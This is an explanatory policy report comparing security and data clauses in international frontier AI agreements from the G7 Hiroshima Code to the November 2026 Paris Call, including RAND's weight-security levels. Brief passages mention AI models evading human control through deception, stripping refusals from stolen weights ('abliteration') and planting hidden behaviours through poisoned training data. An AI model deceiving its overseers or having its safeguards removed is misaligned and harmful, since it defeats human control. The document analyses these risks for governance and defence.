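# Data management and digital security commitments in international frontier AI agreements

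## What the agreements are and what they cover

International frontier AI agreements are the declarations, codes, pledges and treaties in which governments and AI companies have set out, since 2023, how they intend to handle the most capable AI models. The first, from autumn 2023, were a code of conduct from the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, and a declaration from a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The newest is the Paris Call, which came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Some clauses concern digital security, meaning the protection of models, systems and data against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Others concern data management, meaning the rules for collecting, documenting, storing, using, sharing and transferring the data that AI systems learn from or receive. Both kinds of clause are rare, and most are so loosely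 worded that it would be hard to show that a signer had broken one.

### Models, weights and training data

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They also included some narrow systems, built for one kind of task, that could cause harm. Six months later, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Their definition, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also compares models with the most advanced ones but leaves out narrow systems. A dangerous model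 built only for biology could therefore fall within the governments' definition but outside the companies' commitments.

Comparisons with other models also go out of date. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, and neither text specifies whether its developer is still committed to giving it the same protection. The US telecommunications agency NTIA instead defines a "dual-use foundation model" by its abilities. The definition covers, for example, models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It includes such models even if their developers release them with safeguards against those uses.

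The model is counted despite its safeguards because its weights can be stolen. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, given enough of the right chips. Avoiding the cost of training is reason enough to steal them, but a thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, look for misuse and cut off a customer. Someone who steals the weights faces none of these controls and can alter the weights until the model stops refusing. The signers of the Paris Call acknowledge by name the risk from one technique for doing this, "abliteration", in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

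Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. IISD (2026), a sustainable-development institute, reports in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse of these open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. The same should be true of stolen weights. Published weights can no longer be kept secret, which is presumably why the companies at Seoul promised to protect only "proprietary and unreleased" ones. A clause that covers only weights also does not cover distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can copy its abilities without taking its weights.

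Training data is the text, code, images and recordings that a model learns from. Developers pay heavily for some of it, and a rival would gain by copying a good collection. An attacker might prefer to tamper with the data, since a small number of planted examples can teach a model a hidden behaviour. Authors and publishers want to inspect the data for their own work, and privacy regulators want to know whether it contains personal details that the developer had no right to use. Different people are interested in weights and training data for different reasons, so a rule that works for one may not help with the other.

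### Four questions inside "data and security"

Discussions of "data and security" in AI agreements treat at least four separate questions as one: how to protect the model, how to protect other systems from the model, how to govern training data, and how to govern personal and cross-border data.

"AI security" refers to two kinds of protection whose measures have little overlap. One protects a model's weights, code and servers from spies, criminals and disloyal employees. The other protects systems such as banks, hospitals and power grids from break-ins by people using the model or by the model itself. Training a model to refuse to help a customer with a break-in, for example, does not prevent an engineer from stealing the model's files. The G7 governments treated the two separately in the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published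 by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Action 1 includes offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that developers should test for, while action 6 covers the protection of weights and servers. The Paris Call has "safety and security" in its full title, and its signers undertake to reduce misuse of models in the cyber domain, but it has no clause asking developers to guard their weights.

Training data governance covers where the data came from, whether the developer had the right to use it, how good it is and what records exist. Personal and cross-border data governance covers how information about individuals, including what they type into a chatbot, may be handled and which countries it may be sent to. The two overlap because text gathered from the web contains many personal details. But a complete inventory of a training set would not determine whether a hospital in Nairobi may send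 patient records to a server in Virginia. Data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country, likewise does not show what data a model was trained on.

Outside testing can make a model harder to secure. Testers who want to know whether a model could attack other systems may need deep access to it, and each extra person with that access increases the risk that the weights will leak. The companies at Seoul allowed for this by promising public transparency except where, as AGORA records, it would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They said they would still share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

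### Declarations, pledges, codes, standards and treaties

A declaration is a political text that governments endorse without taking on any legal duty. For example, when EU member states approved the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) recorded it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. A voluntary commitment is a public pledge, usually by companies, with no legal penalty written into it.

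A code of conduct sets out recommended practices, often at some length, which organisations may choose to adopt. The G7 governments describe the Hiroshima Code as "voluntary guidance" and invite universities, civil society groups, companies and public bodies to endorse it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI differs because it is tied to a law. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, describes it in *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) as a voluntary tool that helps companies meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that decline to sign the code must still meet those obligations.

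A technical standard, written by a standards body, turns an aim into requirements that an auditor can test. ISO/IEC 27001, for example, covers information security management. A standard has legal force only when a law, contract or agreement refers to it. The Hiroshima text and the Paris Call both support common technical standards for AI, but neither names one.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, or formally consent to it, usually some time after signing. The only treaty among the main texts is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework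 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories and a single ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. The convention therefore does not yet bind anyone. It needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council.

### The main texts side by side

Governments and companies signed different texts at Seoul, so that summit has two rows in the table. "None" means the text has no clause on the subject, even if it contains a related word.

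| Text | Date | Signers | Legal status | Model weights | Incidents | Training data | Data flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Code | October 2023 | Issued by the G7; open to any organisation | Code of conduct, voluntary | Yes: secure storage, limited access, insider-threat detection | Yes: "work towards" sharing and reporting | Yes: developers "encouraged" to manage quality and respect privacy and copyright | None |
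| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Declaration | None | None | None; privacy and data protection named as issues to address | None |
| Seoul Declaration, Statement of Intent and Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Declarations | None | Mention only: monitoring of safety incidents as a possible joint step | Mention only: "effective data management and protection" as a principle | None |
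| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies; 20 since February 2025 | Voluntary commitment | Yes: unreleased weights | None; a general promise to "work toward information sharing" | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 20 states and the EU; only the EU has ratified | Treaty, not in force | None | None | None; Article 11 protects personal data | None |
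| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union (early count) | Declaration | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Declaration | None | None | None | None |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | Declaration; voluntary commitment for companies | None | Yes: share information on serious incidents, explore a mechanism | None | None |

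The data flows column is empty because none of the AI agreements covers the subject. Governments set rules for moving data across borders in trade agreements and privacy laws instead.

Two of the agreements have clauses on model weights, and neither is binding. The treaty, the Council of Europe convention, has no such clause, and one would fit poorly with its scope. Under Article 3, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The research exemption would mostly cover unreleased frontier models on company servers, which are the models most worth stealing. Article 12 does mention security, as one of the requirements that a state "could include" when it promotes reliable AI.

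Broad support has not made the agreements more detailed. The New Delhi Declaration has the most endorsers, 91 according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. They include the United States, China and Russia, but the declaration has no clause in any of the four columns. Having few signers does not guarantee detail either, as the Paris Call shows. The wording of these texts is negotiated, and the parties wanted quite different things from them.

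The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025 (Business Standard, 2025). China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but is not among the 27 countries in the ministers' statement in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's government has endorsed neither of the two texts with a clause on weights, but three Chinese companies have signed one of them, the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed at the start, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, together with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic (MLex, 2025).

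Published lists of the signers differ, so any count needs a date. On signing day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and noted that the text was open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list, a day later, has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The wording also differs, as signers in the Canadian copy call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch copy adds verification, meaning checks by someone other than the party that made the promise.

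Summits also produce side agreements that are easy to confuse with the main text. At New Delhi, a group of AI companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. This is a commitment about handling user data, and the summit's declaration has no such clause.

### Six parts of a commitment that someone can check

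A "yes" in the table can mean a firm duty or only an aspiration. Six questions help tell them apart: who must act, what they must do, to what standard, by when, who checks, and what happens after a breach. None of the texts in the table contains anything like this invented commitment, which answers all six: "Every company on this list will keep unreleased weights at a named security level by 1 January, an accredited auditor will test this each year, and a company that fails will be removed from the list." A security level is a grade of protection defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

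Article 24 of the treaty contains one of the strongest commitments. It requires each state bound by the convention to report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of those same states, "within the first two years after becoming a Party" and periodically after that. The report must cover how the state applies the convention to its public authorities and deals with the risks from private companies, in a format that the Conference will choose. The convention has no penalty for a late or empty report, and Article 29 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention is not in force, so the two-year period has not started for any state.

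The security passage in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is weakly worded. The endorsers "recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. Governments are making the statement, but the only measures it attributes to anyone are industry's. Recognising importance is not an observable act, so there is nothing to set a standard or deadline for, check or breach, and a government could keep its word without doing anything after the summit.

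The Seoul companies' opening promise falls between these two. They committed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The promise specifies the companies, the action and the deadline. It has no appointed checker and no penalty, but outsiders can check whether the companies published on time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, counted published policies from twelve of the twenty companies by December 2025, ten months after the French summit.

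The six questions test whether anyone could tell that a promise had been kept, not how much the promise is worth. Article 24 does well on them but would not protect any model weights. Although Action 6 of the Hiroshima Code sets no deadline or penalty and assigns no one to check compliance, a company's security team could start work from it. The G7 governments specified what to secure (weights, algorithms, servers and datasets) and several ways to do it, such as limited access to weights, regular security reviews and a programme to detect insider threats.

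## How summit texts are negotiated and why the wording stays weak

The host government usually writes the first draft of a summit declaration. Officials in other capitals comment on it, the host looks for wording that nobody will block, governments endorse the result, and a few more join later. At each step, it is easier to weaken a commitment than to strengthen it, though the process was not designed to weaken texts.

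### From the host's draft to the last signature

Suppose a first draft included the sentence "Each government will require developers on its territory to protect unreleased model weights." The host has to decide whether to include such a commitment at all. India organized the New Delhi summit of February 2026 around seven themes, which it called chakras, and security had an obvious place in only one of them, the trustworthiness of AI systems. A host that wants a summit about access and growth may leave the commitment out.

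If the sentence gets into the draft, other governments comment on it. The EU has left the clearest record of this stage, because its member states have to agree before the European Commission can endorse a text on the EU's behalf. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the Commission took drafts of the statement to a working party of officials from the 27 member states on 14, 21 and 31 January and asked for written feedback, according to the Council of the EU (2025). It submitted a revised final version on 4 February. A country with no frontier developer has little reason to accept the hypothetical duty, and a country that has one will ask whether its rivals abroad must comply too. Adding "as appropriate" or "in line with national law" addresses both concerns, but it also lets each government decide what it has promised.

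Governments endorse a declaration as a whole, so one that objects to a single sentence can refuse to endorse any of it. The host then has to decide whether keeping the sentence is worth losing that government's endorsement. Often the easiest solution is to change the verb. For example, "will require developers to protect" becomes "recognise the importance of protecting", which keeps the topic but removes the obligation. Governments can then endorse the sentence whether or not they plan to regulate.

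In the last days before release, the host may be seeking more endorsers rather than negotiating the text. India was due to release the New Delhi Declaration on Friday 20 February but delayed it by a day. "We are just trying to maximise the number," the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Vaishnaw had more than 70 signatories by then, hoped to pass 80, and declined to describe the contents. Governments that join after publication accept the text as it stands, so its commitments get neither stronger nor weaker.

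### The New Delhi draft and the final text

On 10 February 2026, eleven days before India released the declaration, the secretariat of the EU Council sent national officials a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is almost identical. It corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changes one American spelling to a British one and adds a comma. It also omits the number of countries, which the draft had left blank, and lists the endorsers in place of the placeholders A, B and C. No verb became stronger or weaker, and the paragraph on security is unchanged.

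Any bargaining that softened the text must therefore have taken place before 10 February. Negotiators probably made one change in that period, renaming India's proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of tools and benchmarks, the "Trusted AI Commons". *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports the renaming without giving a source, but the February draft already has the new name. On 13 February the Council secretariat circulated the declaration again, this time as the text that the Commission would endorse (Council of the EU, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026). The cover note calls this the second step of the procedure for non-binding instruments. Reopening a sentence at the summit itself would have been awkward with the EU's internal process that far along. The EU announced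 its endorsement on 20 February, a day before India released the text (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026).

The table lists every verb by which the endorsers do something in the declaration, apart from "gathered".

| Verb | Times | What the endorsers apply it to |
|---|---|---|
| recognize | 6 | Affordable access to AI resources; security in AI systems; the Trusted AI Commons; barriers to research infrastructure; collaborations on social empowerment; principles for resilient and efficient AI |
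| take note | 6 | A charter on spreading AI; a collection of AI use cases; a network of science institutions; a platform for sharing lessons; reskilling principles and a workforce playbook; an infrastructure playbook |
| believe | 1 | That AI fulfils its promise only if humanity shares the benefits |
| will work | 1 | Fostering "shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity |
| underscore | 1 | The importance of energy-efficient AI |
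| acknowledge | 1 | That the summit will contribute to cooperation |
| remain committed | 1 | Advancing "our shared aspirations" |
| look forward | 1 | Continued cooperation |

In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document implies neither approval nor disapproval. Recognising something goes a little further, because it concedes that the thing exists or matters. Twelve of the eighteen verbs are one or the other, as the Indian newspaper The Tribune also observed when it called the text voluntary. Of the rest, "will work" and "remain committed" come closest to promises, but nobody could tell whether a government had failed to foster shared understanding. The word "voluntary" also appears ten times in about two pages, attached to nearly every initiative mentioned.

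In the security paragraph, the endorsers first note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "potential" leaves open whether AI has any security aspects. They then recognise the importance of, among other things, "industry-led voluntary measures", which companies can choose for themselves and drop at will. The phrase covers both keeping model weights on isolated machines and holding an annual training day on passwords. The same sentence also mentions "appropriate policy frameworks", which governments that want regulation can cite, but these frameworks must "enable innovation".

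Neither version covers data governance, and the words "data", "privacy", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in either. The closest passage refers to "cross-border AI solutions" that individuals might use, but it doesn't address the information that would cross the border with them. Because the February draft already doesn't mention data, comparing the two versions cannot show whether someone deleted a clause on data earlier or nobody proposed one.

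Reported numbers of endorsers differ mostly because they were counted on different dates. The India summit text had 88 endorsers when it was released on 21 February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists them as 86 countries and two international organisations, while The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) gives only the 86 countries. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 names, including Bangladesh, which joined after the release. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to the 91 that IANS reported on 24 February. The foreign ministry's list has 92 names because it also includes Colombia.

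### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summits had narrower aims. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the Paris summit, describes them in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. At Bletchley in 2023, the UK government wanted to strengthen the science of frontier risks, build towards international cooperation, and give leading companies a venue to present and improve their own frameworks for keeping models safe and secure. From the start, then, companies were responsible for securing models. The governments at Bletchley wrote no clause on model weights, and the one that appeared at Seoul six months later was in the companies' commitments.

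France hosted the next summit, in February 2025, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on new security threats and on the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, away from the venue. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is plainly disappointed, and uses strong language in saying that discussions of risk were "excised". But the location of the security sessions is a matter of fact, and it suggests that they contributed little to the statement.

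A leaked draft of the Paris summit statement was the main topic of conversation on the first morning. The Times reported that the United States had made it a condition that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. On the second day, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation. The United States then refused to sign. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that wording on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason, but the motive is unconfirmed.

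The UK also refused, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The government did not say publicly which questions it meant, but they could have included the theft of model weights, attacks on infrastructure or military use. The prime minister's office also said that it had been unable to agree to every part of the text, according to British media reports cited by The Wire, an Indian news site.

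If the speculation about the American motive is right, the United States objected to subjects the text included, while the UK objected to subjects it left out. France could have met the American objection by deleting words, but meeting the British one would have meant adding security commitments, which other governments might have refused. By The Wire's count, 61 countries backed the statement, including China, France and India, but several countries from the Bletchley process besides the United States and the UK did not.

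A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The UK's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its earlier complaint, since the New Delhi text contains nothing on national security beyond the phrase "potential security aspects". Perhaps the text committed the UK to so little that refusing would have been more damaging than signing, or perhaps British priorities had changed. The American endorsement is easier to understand because the text mentions neither existential risk nor the UN, and it mentions the environment only in relation to AI's demand for energy and natural resources. It also omits the word "inclusivity", even though DGA Group call inclusivity a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's own speech.

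The summits' vocabulary had also moved from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, according to the Carnegie Endowment's overview of its research (2026). Despite this greater emphasis on security, the New Delhi summit imposed no security obligations.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

By autumn 2026 some governments were trying to reach agreement in smaller groups. On 21 September the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a declaration that the most advanced AI must stay under human control. Leaders of more than 20 countries and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined it, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. They asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluations and more openness from companies, and proposed to examine an international oversight mechanism. France, the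 UK, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States and China were not on the list at launch.

Seven weeks later France had its own text, the Paris Call. *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported three days before the meeting that Macron had invited AI practitioners, researchers and business people to the Élysée Palace for 9 November. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including heads of government and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers present the Paris Call as the outcome of that day's discussions, but it has so many careful qualifiers that drafting presumably began before the meeting. They cite earlier work as its basis, including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul company commitments and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which seems to be the Finnish text.

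The signers make three main commitments. The first is that governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" hold test protocols and results. Someone could eventually check whether the repository exists, but the text sets no date for creating it, and the signers decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

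The second commitment, on responsibility, mixes firm and weak wording. The signers promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", as the Dutch government's copy puts it, but only with standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so the promise requires nothing in a country without them. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise to support outside evaluation is qualified three times in one sentence, by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate", and the condition that support be in line with existing practices. A company that lets no outsider test its models today could argue that it is following existing practice. The promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, is fairly firm, but it applies only to operations within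 the developer's control and so would not cover a stolen copy.

The third commitment covers information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. Its most definite promise is that governments will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. An employee who knew that model weights were poorly protected might be able to use one, if the danger counted as systemic. As in the New Delhi text, the word "data" does not appear.

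France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on the day. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, as Stanciuc reported. Macron nonetheless announced on social media that the meeting had produced commitments from everyone on its three priorities.

The published lists of signers differ mainly because they date from different times. Besides governments and companies, the Prime Minister of Canada listed four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. Stanciuc lists the same governments and companies. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, does too, because it took its list from the Canadian statement. The later Dutch list includes no civil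 society groups. New endorsements would explain its three extra governments but not why Sakana AI disappeared, and none of these accounts gives a reason.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the host, the Élysée, mentions verification, but the Canadian copy does not. Canada seems to have posted its statement about an hour before the Élysée did, so it may have used a slightly earlier draft. If so, someone was still arguing for verification on the last day and got the word added to the introduction. The three commitments provide for independent evaluation of models but not for checks on whether signers keep their promises.

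CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc adds in a report that it has no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which developers must stop or add protection. The text supports both criticisms. A signer that did nothing would face no consequence beyond embarrassment, and without a limit even an honest signer could not know when its safeguards had become inadequate. CeSIA's criticism is less fair when applied to the promises on shutdown mechanisms and whistleblower channels, which are more concrete than anything in the New Delhi text.

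### Why governments settle for weak wording

The usual explanation for the weak wording is the need for consensus. New Delhi fits this well, with the most endorsers and the weakest verbs, but small groups have not reliably written firm texts either. The leaders at Seoul represented only ten countries and the EU, and they wrote no clause on model weights. The two existing clauses on weights, from the G7 and from the companies at Seoul, apply only to companies, which suggests that it is easier to be specific about someone else's duties.

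Which countries belong to the group may matter more than how many do. A host that wants the United States to endorse a declaration has to write a text that Washington can accept. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi, as Aletihad (2026) reported. The United States endorsed the declaration the next day, which did not contradict his statement because the text would not have governed anyone. According to DGA Group, external pressure appears to have softened certain provisions. This is plausible because the subjects missing from the text closely match the reported American conditions of 2025, though India may have had its own reasons to avoid disputes over them.

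Another explanation for the weak wording is the host's choice of theme. Brookings, an American think tank, describes the summits' focus as moving from safety in the UK and South Korea to action in Paris, and then to the spread and development of AI in New Delhi. In Carnegie Endowment podcast notes, a participant in all four summits says that Paris turned towards economic opportunity partly because Europeans no longer wanted to be seen only as regulators. The theme clearly affects which subjects get a paragraph, but it doesn't explain well how firm the wording is. If it did, the New Delhi text should contain real commitments on spreading AI widely, which was India's favourite subject. Instead, the endorsers "take note" of a charter on the subject, which they describe as "voluntary and non-binding", so the wording is as weak as it is on security. A safety theme also failed to produce a clause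 on model weights at Bletchley, or at the Élysée in November 2026.

Governments may also keep quiet in public because the subject is secret, though the available evidence points mostly against this. A state that knows how foreign spies attack AI companies will not want to describe it in a communiqué, and the British and American governments have technical institutes that can work with developers privately. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, because the public texts could be silent with or without a secret agreement. But the G7 governments named limited access and insider-threat detection in a public document without revealing anything sensitive, and the UK complained in 2025 that the text dealt too little with national security, which suggests it did not want the subject kept out. Secrecy also hardly explains the absence of training data and privacy, which governments regulate in published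 laws.

Finally, governments may be deliberately taking the hard subjects elsewhere, and some plainly are. On the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, whose other members include Japan, Israel and the UK. The EU endorsed the declaration but, according to DGA Group, withheld support for some of the summit's projects because they duplicated UN mechanisms. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that the UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a global framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026).

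This explanation works for data flows, because trade agreements and privacy laws already contain binding rules. It is less convincing for model weights. Pax Silica is about supply chains, and the demands that Le Monde Informatique lists from the Finnish declaration do not include protecting weights. The forums also have different members. Germany and Spain backed the Finnish text but appear on neither list for the Paris Call, while France, Japan and the UK are listed for the Paris Call but did not back the Finnish text. A government can always say that a duty belongs in another forum, and with this many forums, it may take time for anyone to notice that none has adopted it.

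Some defenders of the summits think critics judge them by the wrong test. Konstantinos Komaitis argues in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) that governments used these meetings to secure practical results, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute at Bletchley and philanthropic funding in France, and never set them up to produce binding multilateral standards. On this view, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to open in Geneva in July 2026, was the place to turn principles into shared norms, including standards for data governance. Komaitis also objects that the New Delhi text does not mention the Dialogue or the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argues that security needs a separate process with technical experts and fewer subjects, because combining extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one summit would weaken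 the results on all of them.

This defence has some merit. The summits brought together officials from rival countries, gave companies an occasion to make their pledges at Seoul, and led to an international scientific report on AI risks. A host that insisted on binding duties might have failed to secure them and lost the meeting as well. New Delhi achieved less by this measure. DGA Group found no concrete progress on standards or evaluations apart from the Trusted AI Commons, which had not yet opened to the public at the end of February.

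A summit can make specific recommendations even though it cannot legislate. The Hiroshima Code is as voluntary as the New Delhi Declaration, but it contains instructions a security engineer can use. The endorsers in New Delhi could have recommended that developers restrict access to unreleased model weights, or record where their training data came from, without creating a legal duty for any government.

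## Commitments to protect model weights

Two of the international agreements call for developers to restrict access to unreleased weights: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at Seoul, and action 6 of the G7's Hiroshima Code. Neither specifies which attackers developers must keep out, so a company whose defences would stop a hobbyist but not a foreign intelligence service could still claim to have kept its promise.

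### Two clauses without an attacker

The Seoul text mentions weights twice. In a list of current best practices, which AGORA reproduces, the signers commit to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" that protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". An insider threat is a danger from someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor. Investing is a strange thing to promise, because a company could keep the promise by spending very little, and even heavy spending might not stop it from losing its weights.

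The other mention is in paragraph III, where each company agrees to explain how it will keep the risks from its models within limits it sets itself. The paragraph lists "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as one example of how it might do so. This at least connects security to danger, since a company has to consider what protection a more dangerous model would need. But because the company chooses the limits, it also chooses when it must strengthen security. Signers may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons, so a company can lower its security target and still comply with the text.

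Much of the wording came from an earlier American pledge. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, the third of which covered "proprietary and unreleased model weights", according to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). When companies signed at Seoul ten months later, the commitment still did not specify which attackers to protect against or how strong the protection should be.

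Action 6 of the Hiroshima Code, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more practical because it includes a process for managing vulnerabilities as well as access limits and regular reviews. Cybersecurity should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", a standard almost any company could claim to meet. The Code is more useful on insider threats, where a company's detection programme should be consistent with how it protects its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". An auditor could check this by comparing the rules for accessing the weights with those for accessing the company's most secret business plans, although a start-up that protects all its secrets badly would still pass.

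The table puts both clauses through the six questions from the beginning of the report.

| Question | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima Code, action 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The 20 companies that have signed | Any organisation developing advanced AI that chooses to follow the code |
| What must they do? | Invest in safeguards; explain security controls in a published framework | Limit access to weights, manage vulnerabilities, detect insider threats, review defences |
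| To what standard? | "Robust", within risk limits that each company sets | "Appropriate" to the risks; for insiders, the company's own practice with trade secrets |
| By when? | Framework by February 2025; no date for the security itself | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody in particular; companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | Nobody yet; the G7 governments promised to develop proposals for monitoring |
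| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing |

A description of the attacker would belong in the third row. Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack and with what means, because without one they cannot tell whether a defence is strong enough. The commitments had good reason to omit a fixed list of controls, since the signers range from chip makers to start-ups and a list would have suited few of them and soon become outdated. That doesn't explain why they also omit the attacker, which each company could have named for itself.

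### RAND's five security levels

In the year of the Seoul summit, the American research organisation RAND (2024) published a scale of security levels for protecting model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to seizing a data centre by force. Experts estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, and RAND then defined a security level for each class. It generally introduces a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it counters.

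RAND says the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, have leaked and cannot be recovered. It cites press reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. Both companies signed the Seoul commitments a few months after the Mistral report.

| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop | Typical defences added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, software updates, a reputable cloud provider |
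| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; logs of sensitive access; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; insider-threat programme; decoys; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
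| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also have everything from the first three. Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means using chips that isolate data while processing it, so that even someone who controls the machine cannot easily read the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

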